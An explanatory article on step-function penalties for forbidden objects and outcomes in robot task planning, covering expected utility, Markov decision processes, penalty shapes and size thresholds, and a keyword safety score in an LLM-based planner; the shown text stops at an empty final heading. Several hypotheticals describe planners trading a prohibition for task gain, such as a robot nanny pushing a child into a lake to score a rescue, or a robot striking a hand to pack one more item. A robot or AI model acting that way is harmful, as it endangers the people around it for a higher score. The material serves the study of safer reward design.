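# Step-function utilities for forbidden objects and outcomes in robot task planning

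## How a robot planner scores its plans

In many robots, software called a planner decides what to do next by comparing possible sequences of actions. Planners commonly give each sequence a number, called its utility, and choose the sequence with the highest. To rule something out, such as picking up a weapon or striking a person, designers can add a term called a step-function utility to this number. The term is zero while the robot keeps the rule and drops sharply once the robot breaks it. The term's effect depends on the rest of the score and on how the planner uses the score.

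### States, actions and plans

A state describes the world at one moment. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020) builds states out of variables. Its kitchen example has five: where the robot is, what it is holding, where the pizza is, where the book is, and whether the pizza has been cooked. Those five variables already allow 600 states, and the number grows exponentially as variables are added.

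An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can carry it out, and effects, which change a few of the variables and leave the others as they were. To pick up the pizza, the robot must be where the pizza is and have an empty hand; afterwards its hand holds the pizza. A plan is a sequence of actions, each of which leaves the world in a state that meets the next one's preconditions. Getting the pizza cooked and onto the plate takes eight actions: go to the box, pick up the pizza, carry it to the oven, put it down, cook it, pick it up again, carry it to the plate, and put it down.

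The goal in this example fixes two variables, the pizza's location and whether it is cooked. In the formalism that Garrett and colleagues describe, any variable the goal leaves out may end up with any value, so a plan that finished with the book in the oven would reach the goal equally well.

Task planning means choosing the steps a robot will take, and motion planning means working out how its arm should move to carry out each step. *Agentic Robotics* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot putting a cup in a closed cabinet: opening the cabinet first is a task-level choice, while finding a path for the arm is a motion-planning problem. How hard to grip the cup belongs to a third level, control. The levels depend on each other. If a robot is told to put a pot on a burner where a kettle is standing, no arm movement can complete the obvious plan, so the planner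 needs a different list of steps that starts with moving the kettle. In another example from Garrett and colleagues, a green block keeps the gripper from reaching a blue cup, and the planner works out unprompted that the robot should move the block first. Clearing obstacles like this is ordinary, useful behaviour, and a good planner does it without a human listing the obstacles.

### Utility and expected utility

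A goal divides plans into those that reach it and those that fail, and classical planning treats all plans that reach it as equally good. This is too coarse for many jobs. For example, packing nine items out of ten is better than packing two, although neither finishes the task. A utility function can represent such differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) defines it as an assignment of real numbers to consequences, such that the decision-maker prefers the consequence with the higher number and is indifferent between two that have the same number. Indifference here means only that the numbers are equal.

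Robots rarely know exactly what an action will lead to. The standard treatment is to take each possible outcome, multiply its utility by its probability, and add up the results:

EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

A plan's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella therefore scores 5 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, their order is the same, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 ×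 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

Under uncertainty, how far apart the utilities are matters as well as their order. Their overall scale is arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which option the planner chooses. A penalty of 50 is therefore large or small only relative to the rest of the score.

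### The Markov decision process

Most research on planning under uncertainty is based on the Markov decision process. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, explain it with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee and tidies a laboratory. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of every possible next state for each action in each state. For example, when the robot tries to move to the neighbouring room, it might succeed 90% of the time and stay put the other 10%. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one, so the planner can ignore how the world got there.

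Some changes do not come from the robot, such as mail arriving, someone asking for coffee, or people making a mess of the laboratory. Boutilier and colleagues call these exogenous events and build them into the transition probabilities, for instance by giving mail a 0.2 chance of arriving at each step. They model human behaviour in the same way, as events that happen with a certain probability and that the robot does not choose.

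The last ingredient is the reward, a number attached to being in a state. A designer can also attach a cost to taking a particular action in a particular state. The value of a whole history is then the sum of the rewards minus the costs:

V = Σ γᵗ (reward at step t − cost at step t)

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, later rewards count for less than earlier ones, which keeps the sum finite when the robot runs indefinitely. In one of the paper's examples, the office robot receives a reward of 10 in every state where no mail is waiting and it is carrying none. In a short run where mail arrives and the robot collects and delivers it, the robot receives this reward twice, at the start and at the end, for a total of 20. Subtracting 1 for each of the four actions in between brings the total to 16. With a discount factor of 0.9, the second reward, which comes five steps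 after the first, shrinks from 10 to about 5.9.

A solution to such a problem is usually a policy, a rule that picks an action based on what the robot has observed so far. A fixed list of steps is a special case that ignores the observations. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected value, averaged over the histories that might follow. The current state is often uncertain too. The office robot's mail sensor reports mail 92% of the time when there is some in the box and 5% of the time when there is none, so the planner must use probabilities for the present as well as the future.

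Adding up rewards state by state is convenient, but it can favor harmful plans. In *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022) imagine a robot nanny beside a lake. A child in the water has a utility of −0.2, since the child might not drown, and a rescued child has 0.5. Leaving the child on the bank earns 0. A robot confident of its swimming can therefore gain 0.3 by pushing the child in and pulling it out again. Each number looks reasonable by itself, but the sum doesn't depend on who put the child in the water. Yun and colleagues argue for scoring the whole sequence, including some measure of the robot's responsibility, although each scoring rule they try has only some of the properties they want.

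### Several objectives in one score

Real tasks have several aims. A packing robot should work quickly, handle goods gently and use little power. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual approach, which is to combine these aims in a single additive reward. An engineer assigns points and penalties to events, runs the system, and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour looks acceptable. For a reservoir with a power plant, the engineer might assign a reward for generating electricity, a small penalty whenever farmers go short of water and a large penalty for a flood.

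Hayes and colleagues consider this a poor method. The engineer tries only a handful of the possible weightings and may stop at one that is far from the best. Doubling the weight on one aim does not double how well the system achieves it. Engineers also end up deciding trade-offs that someone else should decide, perhaps a government in the reservoir's case. Combining the aims into a single total also makes the system's choices hard to explain. If a robot smashed a vase, the explanation may be that swerving would have lowered the total by 3.451. If the designers had kept the aims separate, the explanation might have been that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%, which a person can judge.

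These objections apply especially to safety. When a prohibition is one more term in a sum, the planner trades it against speed and output at a rate implied by the chosen numbers, even if nobody meant to set one. The single sum is still very common, and it is practical because standard planning methods take one number per plan, so a designer can add a prohibition without changing the rest of the planner.

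### Robots that do not rank plans

A scoring term can only influence a robot that scores its options, and many current robots do compare options in some form. Hu and colleagues describe SayCan, which multiplies a language model's estimate of how relevant a skill is to the task by a learned estimate of how likely the skill is to succeed, and runs the skill with the highest product. Without the success estimate, the share of good plans in its test kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. A newer system, Cosmos Policy, predicts the result of each short sequence of actions, assigns the result a value and executes the sequence with the highest value.

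Other systems choose actions without comparing plans. Vision-language-action models such as RT-2 and π0 take in camera images and an instruction and output movements directly. General-purpose models can now do something similar. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra command a robot arm without a specialised action model. It handled basic pick-and-place jobs reliably, but its success rate across all the real-world tasks was 40%, and its failures included unsafe grasps. These systems have no list of scored plans for a penalty to reorder. A designer can create one by having the model propose several actions and a separate evaluator rank them. Hu and colleagues point out that this helps only if the proposals include a useful one and the evaluator ranks them correctly.

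### The packing robot

Suppose a robot arm stands at a table with an open box and ten items to pack. Each packed item is worth 1, and nothing else affects the score. Seven items lie free, and the other three lie under a knife. The robot works inside an area marked on the table, and a person sometimes reaches into that area.

In plan A, the robot leaves the knife alone and packs the seven free items, for a task utility of 7. In plan B, it picks up the knife, lays it aside and packs all ten items, for a task utility of 10. In Markov decision process terms, the state records where each item and the knife are, what the gripper holds and whether the person's hand is in the work area. The actions are picking up and putting down, and the person reaching in is an exogenous event.

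The planner picks B, because 10 is more than 7. It still prefers B if the robot might fumble the knife. If that happens with probability q and the robot then packs only the seven free items, plan B's expected utility is 7 + 3(1 − q), which is above 7 unless failure is certain. Discounting shrinks the three extra points, but they remain a gain because the robot can pack the free items first. A penalty for each movement can change the choice. If every pick-and-place subtracts c, plan A loses 7c and plan B loses 11c, counting the knife, so B stays ahead as long as c is below 0.75. A higher penalty would stop the robot from moving the knife, but it would also stop it from moving a folded towel in the same spot.

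The planner is working correctly and treats the knife as an object in the way, like the green block in the kitchen. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the general pattern with a robot that has to move a box across a room and finds a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. According to the paper, an objective that covers one aspect of the surroundings may implicitly express indifference about the others, and even a tiny advantage for the task can then justify a major disruption. The packing score is the same whether or not the gripper holds a knife, so three items are more than enough reason to pick it up.

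The score also doesn't account for harm to the person. If the arm strikes a hand that has reached into the work area, the score stays at 7 or 10 unless the collision makes the robot lose an item. Such a collision can happen as easily under either plan, so leaving the knife alone does not remove the risk.

The designer of this robot wants to forbid it from holding a weapon in its gripper and from touching a person. The first prohibition mostly concerns task planning, since it depends on whether a step like "pick up the knife" appears in the plan. The second depends largely on how the arm moves and on where the person's hand is, which the robot can predict only in part. The designer has to work out how to include both prohibitions in a score that so far counts only packed items.

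## What a step-function utility is

To define a step-function utility exactly, let F be the set of forbidden states and P a positive number called the penalty. The term for a state s is then

u(s) = −P if s is in F, and 0 otherwise.

The planner adds this term to the task utility. Suppose the designer of the packing robot counts the knife as a weapon and includes in F every state in which the gripper holds a weapon. With P = 50, plan A still scores 7 because it leaves the knife alone. Plan B drops from 10 to −40, so the robot chooses plan A, packs seven items and stops. The advantage over a general penalty for movement is that moving a folded towel doesn't lower the score. The value 50 is arbitrary, because the P required depends on how much the robot can gain by breaking the rule.

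This calculation applies the penalty once per plan. In a Markov decision process, each state has its own reward, so a robot that holds the knife for four time steps loses 200. A one-time penalty gives a robot that has already picked up the knife no further reason to put it down. Applying the penalty at every step gives the robot a reason to let go quickly, but it also penalizes a slow, careful transfer of the knife more than a quick, careless one.

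Vehicle controllers often use a step in exactly this form, with the sign reversed because they minimise a cost function. *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller for a simulated car on a race track. It uses a map with 1 at every point outside the track and 0 at every point inside. The controller looks up each predicted position in the map and multiplies the value by 10,000, reduced by a tenth for each time step into the future. *Learning Terrain-Aware Kinodynamic Model for Autonomous Off-Road Rally Driving* (2023) uses the same kind of map, multiplied by a "sufficiently large constant".

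The forbidden set can depend on more than position. In *Autonomous Racing with AutoRally Vehicles and Differential Games* (2017), a car receives a penalty of 10,000 for a collision only if it was the car behind. When the researchers penalized it for every collision, it drove too cautiously and kept moving out of the way of the car pursuing it.

### Other shapes a penalty can take

For the rule against touching a person, suppose the robot can measure the gap between its arm and the person's hand and, after contact, how far the arm pushes the hand. The table compares five penalties on this scale, with numbers chosen only to show each penalty's shape.

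| Penalty | 5 cm away | 1 cm away | Pushes hand 1 cm | Pushes hand 5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, P = 50 | 0 | 0 | −50 | −50 |
| Linear, 10 per cm pushed | 0 | 0 | −10 | −50 |
| Sigmoid, height 50 | −0.3 | −13 | −37 | −50 |
| Barrier, starting at 10 cm | −7 | −23 | no finite value | no finite value |
| Loss-averse curve | 0 | 0 | −1.7 | −147 |

The linear penalty grows in proportion to the push. The sigmoid is a smoothed step, −50/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the distance in centimetres past the point of contact. The barrier is 10 × ln(gap/10) for gaps below 10 cm, and it falls without limit as the gap closes.

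The loss-averse curve comes from Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*. They apply it to each objective before adding the results, so that losses weigh more than gains of the same size. A gain of x becomes ln(x + 1) and a loss of x becomes 1 − eˣ, so a gain of 3 counts as 1.4 and a loss of 3 as −19. The curve is concave, so each further unit of loss lowers the total more than the one before.

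Designers often mix these shapes. *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras, 2022) describes a racing controller that uses a true step for obstacles, with a cost of 1 inside a circle around each obstacle and 0 outside it. For the edge of the track, the controller uses a smooth approximation of a step, built from the arctangent function, which equals 0.5 on the boundary and falls to about 0.03 at a distance of 0.1 inside the track.

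Most of these alternatives don't apply to the knife, because the gripper either holds it or doesn't, and a step is the natural way to score a yes-or-no fact. Contact with a person comes in degrees, so the choice of shape matters there.

### Flat on both sides of the edge

Outside the forbidden set the term is zero, so it doesn't change as a path approaches the edge. A path that passes 1 cm from the person's hand gets the same score from this term as one that passes a metre away. If the closer path is also a little shorter, and there is any penalty on movement, the planner will choose it. This is risky because the arm and the hand don't always go exactly where the robot predicted.

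Designers can add a warning zone before a limit. *STORM* (Bhardwaj, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2021), which describes a planning system for robot arms, does this for each joint. The penalty is zero through most of the joint's range and starts to rise in the last 10% at either end. Kim and colleagues combined a gradual penalty with a step to stop their car from sliding sideways. The penalty is the square of the slip angle, plus 10,000 if the angle exceeds 0.2 radians. An angle of 0.19 gives a penalty of about 0.04, while an angle of 0.21 gives slightly more than 10,000. The squared term favours small angles throughout, but it is tiny compared with the step. A designer can also enlarge the forbidden set by a margin, which moves the edge further from the person but leaves it just as abrupt.

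The term is also flat inside the forbidden set, so slight and grave violations receive the same penalty. Suppose that under one plan the robot brushes the person's sleeve and packs nine items, and under another it strikes the person's hand hard and packs ten. With a single penalty of 50, the first plan scores −41 and the second −40. If these were the only two plans, the planner would choose the hard blow to pack one more item. The linear and loss-averse penalties would reverse this choice if they grew steeply enough with the force of the contact.

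Yin and colleagues similarly criticize rules that limit only the probability of a violation, because they ignore how serious an accident would be. Their controller simulates each candidate path many times with random disturbances and averages the cost over the worst share of the outcomes. That average can reflect severity only if the underlying cost does. If the cost at each moment is either 0 or 1, a glancing touch and a crash of the same duration receive the same cost.

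Smith and colleagues tested the effect of turning a smooth utility curve into a step function. Their simulated agents learned small tasks on a grid with two objectives, finishing the job and avoiding damage. In one task, the agent delivers bottles and may drop and break some on the way. With the smooth, loss-averse curve, agents averaged about 6.6 during learning on a score that combined both objectives. The researchers then rounded the damage values to increasingly coarse steps before applying the curve. The average fell to 4.1 with steps of 1 and to 1.4 with steps of 100. An older method that uses a fixed threshold averaged 1.8.

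The result did not hold in every experiment. When the bottles were unbreakable, coarser steps in the damage objective slightly improved the score. In a task where an agent can push a box irretrievably into a corner, the threshold method did far better than the smooth curve, scoring 10.8 against −10.3. After learning had finished, the best smooth curve and the threshold method differed very little. In these experiments, flatness therefore mainly hurt agents that were still learning where the damage was, and it is less of a problem for a planner that already knows its forbidden set.

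### Optimisers that need a slope

Some motion planners improve a path through many small adjustments. They compute a gradient, which is how much the score would change if each number describing the path changed slightly, and then shift the path in the direction that raises the score. A step doesn't show which way to shift the path, because its slope is zero on both sides of the edge and undefined at the edge. If a planned path runs through the person's hand and every slightly different path does too, the gradient is the same as it would be with no hand there.

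When the arm's movement has random error, contact becomes gradually more likely as the planned path gets nearer to the hand, so the expected penalty, P times the probability of contact, grows smoothly. The expected penalty then has a slope, but a planner can easily fail to find it. Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, prove this with a bare step function plus random noise. A planner that simulates many noisy movements and averages the slope at each one gets exactly zero, because every sample lands on a flat part. The sampled slopes are all identical, so checking how much they vary doesn't reveal the error. Estimates that use only the samples' scores, not their slopes, are correct on average but often noisy.

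Replacing the step with a very steep sigmoid does not fully solve the problem, because nearly every sampled slope is then close to zero and a rare one is enormous. Suh and colleagues illustrate this with a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally very large. If it equals 1,000 with probability 1 in 1,000, and zero otherwise, its true average is 1, but about nine in ten batches of 100 samples contain only zeros.

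It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reproduced the effect in controlled examples, but it seemed to do little harm on standard robot control tasks. Their method performed well on those tasks simply by limiting the ordinary random variation of the estimates. Standard control tasks don't necessarily include a deliberate drop of thousands of points, so the finding may not apply to a large penalty.

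The usual remedy is to replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. *ParaMaP* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes maps that store the distance from every point in space to the nearest obstacle. A planner can turn that distance into a smooth collision penalty, although building the map takes a lot of computation. The same difficulty arises when a robot is supposed to make contact. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) explains that a score based only on an object's motion provides no gradient until the robot touches the object, but that a softened contact model can supply a substitute.

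Some safety software, such as the protective layer in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), requires every safety condition to be continuously differentiable, meaning that its slope exists everywhere and never jumps. To protect a person's hand, a designer can meet this requirement by using the distance to the hand. No distance works as well for a rule against holding a weapon. A robot can measure the distance from its gripper to a knife, but penalizing it for getting close would also discourage it from reaching past the knife for an apple.

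Many planners do not need the slope of the utility function. A task planner, for example, can compare two plans by their total utilities alone. For arm and vehicle motion, *Natural Functional Gradients for Smooth Trajectory Optimization* (2026) notes that collision checks and pass-or-fail tests often rule out gradients, and that methods that only evaluate candidate paths are therefore widely used.

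Kim and colleagues' controller belongs to this family. It makes 10,000 randomly altered copies of its previous sequence of commands, predicts where each would take the car and adds up the costs. It then averages the copies, weighting each by e^(−d/15), where d is the difference between its cost and the lowest cost. A copy that leaves the track immediately has a cost of about 10,000, so its weight is about e⁻⁶⁶⁷, which is effectively zero. The step therefore removes bad candidates from the average, and its flatness doesn't matter because the calculation doesn't use slopes.

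Sampling also has weaknesses. At least some samples must land outside the forbidden set, because a step penalises all the samples inside it equally, however close they are to getting out. Averaging acceptable paths can also produce a forbidden one, since the average of a path to the left of the hand and a path to the right may go through it. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, the car lost control on the sharpest corners under the original version of the method. The weighting had favoured jerky command sequences that avoided the step penalty, and the resulting commands made the car unstable. With a version that also penalised abrupt changes, the car completed every lap.

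### A multiplied step: Grounded Decoding

Planners built on language models often multiply scores where other planners add them. SayCan, for example, multiplies relevance by the chance of success. *Grounded Decoding* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2023) extended this idea to safety in a box-packing experiment with knives on the table. The experiment used InstructGPT, which is now several generations old, but the safety term is an unusually clear example of a step function.

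The language model writes commands such as "pick up the apple and place it on the brown box", and a separate system carries them out in a simulator. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability based on the user's instruction and the text so far. The planner multiplies this by a grounding score, which represents facts and rules that the language model has no access to:

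next token = the w that maximises p_LLM(w | instruction, text so far) × p_G(text so far + w | s)

Here s is the state of the world, and p_G is itself a product of up to three scores. An affordance score, computed from a camera image, estimates whether the robot can do what the text describes. A preference score favours objects that a particular user likes. The safety score is

p_S = ε/Z if the text contains "red" or "knife", and 1/Z otherwise.

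Knives and red boxes represented hazardous objects. Z is a scaling constant that does not affect which token is selected, and ε is a number close to zero that Huang and colleagues included to keep the whole product from becoming zero.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Because a logarithm rises whenever its argument does, the ranking of the tokens stays the same:

log score = ln p_LLM + ln p_affordance + ln p_preference + ln p_S

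Without the constant Z, the last term is 0 for permitted text and ln ε for forbidden text, which makes it a step-function utility with penalty P = −ln ε. Huang and colleagues specify ε only as approximately zero. If ε were one in a million, the penalty would be about 13.8.

Suppose the text so far is "pick up the", and the language model gives "knife" a probability of 0.6 and "apple" 0.05, with the other scores equal. In logarithms these are −0.5 and −3.0, so "knife" scores higher without the safety term. The safety term lowers "knife" to −14.3, well below "apple". "Knife" could still score highest if the language model gave it more than a million times the probability of every alternative. Huang and colleagues present the term as a way to enforce hard constraints, but any ε above zero makes it a finite penalty. Setting ε to zero would remove the forbidden token, since the logarithm of zero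 is minus infinity. Many text generators work this way. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general method, in which a mask of zeros and ones sets the probability of every token that fails a check to zero.

The preference score differs from the prohibition score only in having a much smaller step. It is 0.5 if the text names one of the user's two preferred objects and 0.1 if it doesn't. The logarithms of these scores differ by 1.6, so another object still outscores a preferred one if the language model gives it more than five times the probability.

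The safety score in this system is flat too. Once the text contains "knife", every continuation contains it as well, so the score no longer distinguishes between them. The score also does not change before the word appears, even when a violation is hard to avoid. If a knife is the only object left within reach, for example, "pick up the" has no safe completion that the robot can carry out. A more recent robot planner, *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), deals with such dead ends by weighting each token by the probability that it leads to a complete plan within the rules.

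Huang and colleagues ran each task 20 times. They compared the language model alone with two versions of their method: greedy search, which picks the single best token at each step, and beam search, which tracks several partial commands at once.

| Box-packing task | Safety score used | Language model alone | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack the objects into the brown box | yes | 5% | 100% | 90% |
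| Pack the objects into the boxes | yes | 5% | 75% | 70% |
| Put snacks on the right side | no | 15% | 40% | 55% |
| Pack a picnic box | yes | 20% | 100% | 95% |
| Average | | 11% | 79% | 78% |

The safety score accounts for only part of the large improvement. The language model alone also lacked the affordance score, so it had no information about which objects were on the table. Success also improved on the snack task, where the planner used no safety score. The figures measure completed tasks, not how often the robot handled a knife.

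The safety score depends only on the words in the text. The rule does not use the state of the world, s, although the notation p_S(text | s) includes it. The rule gives the full penalty to a command to pick up a red apple and no penalty to one that describes a knife without using the word "knife".

### A binary reward for touching obstacles

Tao, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Multi-Phase Multi-Objective Dexterous Manipulation with Adaptive Hierarchical Curriculum*, based their step on physical movement. Their robot arm had to learn to push a cube off a table without disturbing the objects around it. At each moment the obstacle term was

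f₁ = −1 if any obstacle is moving, and 1 otherwise.

Utility drops by 2 whether the arm nudges an obstacle or sends it flying. An obstacle that has fallen over and come to rest does not lower utility any further.

The formula gives a reward of 1 for an undisturbed table, whereas the accompanying text gives 0. The robot collects this reward at every time step, so a reward of 1, unlike 0, lets it gain by taking longer while the table is undisturbed.

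Two more binary rewards encouraged the robot to push the cube outwards and to finish quickly. Tao and colleagues trained the robot in four ways, each combining the same three rewards differently. When they added the rewards with equal weight, the robot touched obstacles 39 times in 40 trials and completed the task in 4. When the robot learned which objective to put first in each phase of the movement, it touched obstacles twice and succeeded 37 times. With a fixed order of priorities throughout, it succeeded 30 times but touched obstacles 36 times.

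The equal-weight robot is weak evidence that the obstacle penalty was too small, because it had barely learned to push the cube. The fixed-order robot is stronger evidence, because it could do the task but kept hitting obstacles even though its score included a clear penalty for every disturbance.

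## How large a finite penalty must be

In the packing example, plan A leaves the knife alone and scores 7, while plan B moves the knife and scores 10 − P. The robot prefers plan A if 7 is greater than 10 − P, so the penalty must exceed 3. The earlier value of 50 was far more than this table requires. With P = 3 the plans tie. With P = 2 the robot moves the knife, packs all ten items and scores 8, one more than under plan A.

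A finite penalty therefore works as a price, and the robot will break the rule whenever doing so earns more than P.

### The largest gain from a violation

When every outcome is certain, a single comparison gives the required penalty. Let U_break be the highest task utility of any plan that breaks the rule, and U_keep the highest of any plan that keeps it. Every plan that breaks the rule loses at least P, so the best rule-keeping plan wins if

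P > U_break − U_keep

The right-hand side is the most the robot can gain from a violation. It is 3 on this table but would be 5 if the knife lay on five items, and the designer rarely knows the arrangement in advance. A more cautious choice is to set P above the whole range of the task utility. The robot can pack between zero and ten items, so any P above 10 works for every arrangement in which the robot can keep the rule.

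If the penalty P applies at every time step, the total penalty depends on how long the violation lasts. A robot that needs four steps to move the knife incurs a total penalty of 4P, so a P slightly above 0.75 is enough to deter it. If the robot later gets a faster arm that moves the knife in two steps, the total falls to about 1.5, and the robot goes back to moving the knife. A per-step penalty must therefore be large enough to deter the quickest violation the robot can manage.

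A penalty that once worked can also become too small when the task changes. If the owner raises the value of each item from 1 to 20, moving the knife gains 60 points, and a penalty of 50 no longer prevents it. If the task utility has no upper limit, no fixed penalty is always large enough. For example, if the knife blocks a conveyor belt that would deliver one 1-point item per step forever, the total outweighs a penalty of 50 at the 51st item. Discounting limits the value of this stream to 1/(1 − γ). That is 20 points when γ is 0.95 and 100 points when γ is 0.99, so a penalty of 50 is large enough in the first case and too small in the second.

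The same arithmetic applies to robots that add up several motives. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (2024) describes a robot whose score is a weighted sum of its purposes. In one scenario, a user gives a negative utility to approaching a person at night, with a weight of 5, while charging the battery has a weight of 2. Suppose that approaching the sleeping person has a utility of −2 and charging has 0.5. The weighted values are −10 and +1, so a robot that disturbs the person on its way to the charger scores −9. Staying put scores 0, so the prohibition holds. However, charging is worth more as the battery empties. Once its utility rises above 5, its weighted value exceeds 10, and the robot will disturb the person if there is no other way to the charger. Testing the robot only with a half-full battery would not reveal this.

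*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) uses the gap between U_break and U_keep to put an upper bound on how much the best policy will violate a cost limit, even when a violation is uncertain. In the packing example, the best policy scores at least 7, because the robot can always follow plan A, and it earns at most 10 from the task. Its expected penalty is therefore at most 3, so with P = 50 the chance of a violation is at most 3/50, or 6%.

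### Violations that come later

Discounting weakens a penalty that arrives late. Suppose the robot can earn 3 extra points at once by starting an arm movement that it cannot interrupt, and the movement ends 24 steps later with the arm against the person's hand. With P = 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty counts as

10 × 0.95²⁴ ≈ 2.92

The discounted penalty is less than the gain of 3, so the robot starts the movement. If the contact came immediately, the same penalty would be more than three times the gain. To deter the robot, P must be at least 10.3 if the contact comes 24 steps after the movement starts, about 507 if it comes after 100 steps, and about 86,000 if it comes after 200.

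A designer can cancel this effect by making the penalty grow with time. Jiang and colleagues divide the penalty at step t by γᵗ, the same factor by which discounting multiplies it. In the example, the robot would then lose 34.2 points at step 24, which equals 10 points after discounting to the start.

Another remedy is to apply the discount factor only in unsafe states. *RECREG* (2026) does this, so a delay before the first violation does not reduce its cost. The paper proves that a policy that minimises a cost discounted this way is as safe as possible, provided that some policy has a non-zero chance of staying safe.

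### Safe value functions

In the last example, the robot could not avoid the violation once the movement had begun, even though the arm had not yet touched anyone. The same is true of an arm swinging towards a hand too fast to stop in time. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which the robot can avoid a violation forever. A penalty is large enough if the best-scoring behaviour never leaves this set.

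Their main theorem applies when actions have deterministic results, rewards are bounded, the run ends at the first violation, and the robot starts inside the viability kernel. It also requires that once the robot leaves the kernel, a violation follows within T steps, whatever the robot does. Under these conditions, with any penalty above a finite threshold, the best-scoring behaviour keeps the rule and earns as much from the task as any rule-keeping behaviour could.

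The proof compares states inside and outside the kernel. Outside it, the robot can collect task rewards for at most T more steps before it incurs the penalty, which discounting reduces to no less than γᵀP. Raising P therefore lowers the value of every state outside the kernel without limit. Inside the kernel, the robot can always continue without a violation, so the value of these states cannot fall below a fixed level. If P is large enough, any step out of the kernel has a lower value than any step that stays inside.

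In slightly simplified form, the threshold is

P* = [r_max(1 + γ + … + γᵀ) + (r_max − r_min)/γ − V_min] / γᵀ

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step, and V_min is the lowest value of any state in the kernel for a robot that follows the rule and otherwise does as well as it can. The first term is the most the robot can earn between leaving the kernel and the violation. The second allows for the reward on the step that takes it out of the kernel. Subtracting V_min accounts for what the robot could have earned by staying inside, and dividing by γᵀ makes up for the delay.

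Suppose the packing robot earns between 0 and 1 point per step, V_min is 0 and the discount factor is 0.95. If T is 24, the formula gives a threshold of about 53. This is higher than the 10.3 in the previous example because it covers the worst case, in which the robot also earns a point on every step before the contact. If T is 100, the threshold rises to about 3,500. The formula gives a penalty that is certain to be large enough, but a smaller one may also work. Massiani and colleagues note that designers often cannot calculate the smallest sufficient penalty.

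The threshold grows exponentially with the time to failure, so a planner with a short horizon needs a very large penalty to deter slow accidents. A longer horizon (a γ closer to 1) or an earlier penalty reduces this effect. If the robot were penalized on leaving the kernel instead of at the moment of contact, the division by γᵀ would disappear, and the thresholds would fall from 53 to about 16 and from 3,500 to about 21. This is difficult because designers seldom know exactly where the kernel ends.

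*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) derives a similar dependence for robots that learn from recorded data. How low the estimated value of an unsafe action must be depends on the number of steps until the violation and on the largest and smallest rewards along the way.

The assumption about T does not hold in many smooth continuous-time models, where a robot just outside the kernel can take arbitrarily long to fail. T then has no upper limit, and the formula gives no finite threshold. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are often unrealistic on this point, since real machines that lose their balance do fall over.

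A penalty also can't enforce a rule that allows occasional violations. Massiani and colleagues give an example with one safe action, worth nothing, and one that earns a point and then leads to a violation. The robot always takes the second action if the penalty is below 10 and never does if it is above 10. At exactly 10, the two actions have the same value, so the robot may choose either at any frequency. No penalty makes the robot take the risky action 10% of the time and no more.

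### Policies that sometimes pick a worse action

*Safe Value Functions* assumes a robot that always takes the action with the highest value. But many robots learn policies that choose actions at random, giving better actions a higher probability. A common method, entropy regularisation, rewards the robot for varying its choices. The resulting policy selects each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/α), where α is a setting called the temperature.

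No finite penalty rules out a violation under such a policy, because every action has a nonzero probability. If the packing robot chose between its two plans this way, with P = 3.1 and a temperature of 1, it would still pick up the knife 48% of the time. Raising P to 10 would reduce this to 0.09%, but raising the temperature to 5 as well would make it 20%.

In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove that a large enough penalty can make the probability of an unsafe action as small as the designer likes. They also prove that once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action is always safe, so a robot that takes only that action after training obeys the rule. In a small grid world with a cliff, any fixed penalty stopped working once the temperature was high enough, so the penalty has to rise with the temperature.

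The same researchers trained a simulated pendulum with a penalty of 90 for tipping more than 90° from upright. The reward encouraged it to lean at 40°, an angle from which its motor was too weak to recover. The trained policies leaned towards 40° but stopped while they could still recover, as they should if the penalty is sufficient. At higher temperatures they stayed closer to upright and coped better with random disturbances to their movements. For a simulated hopping robot with a penalty of 500, high temperatures sometimes produced a robot that stood still and collected the reward for not falling, which is safe but doesn't do the robot's job.

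### The Minmax penalty

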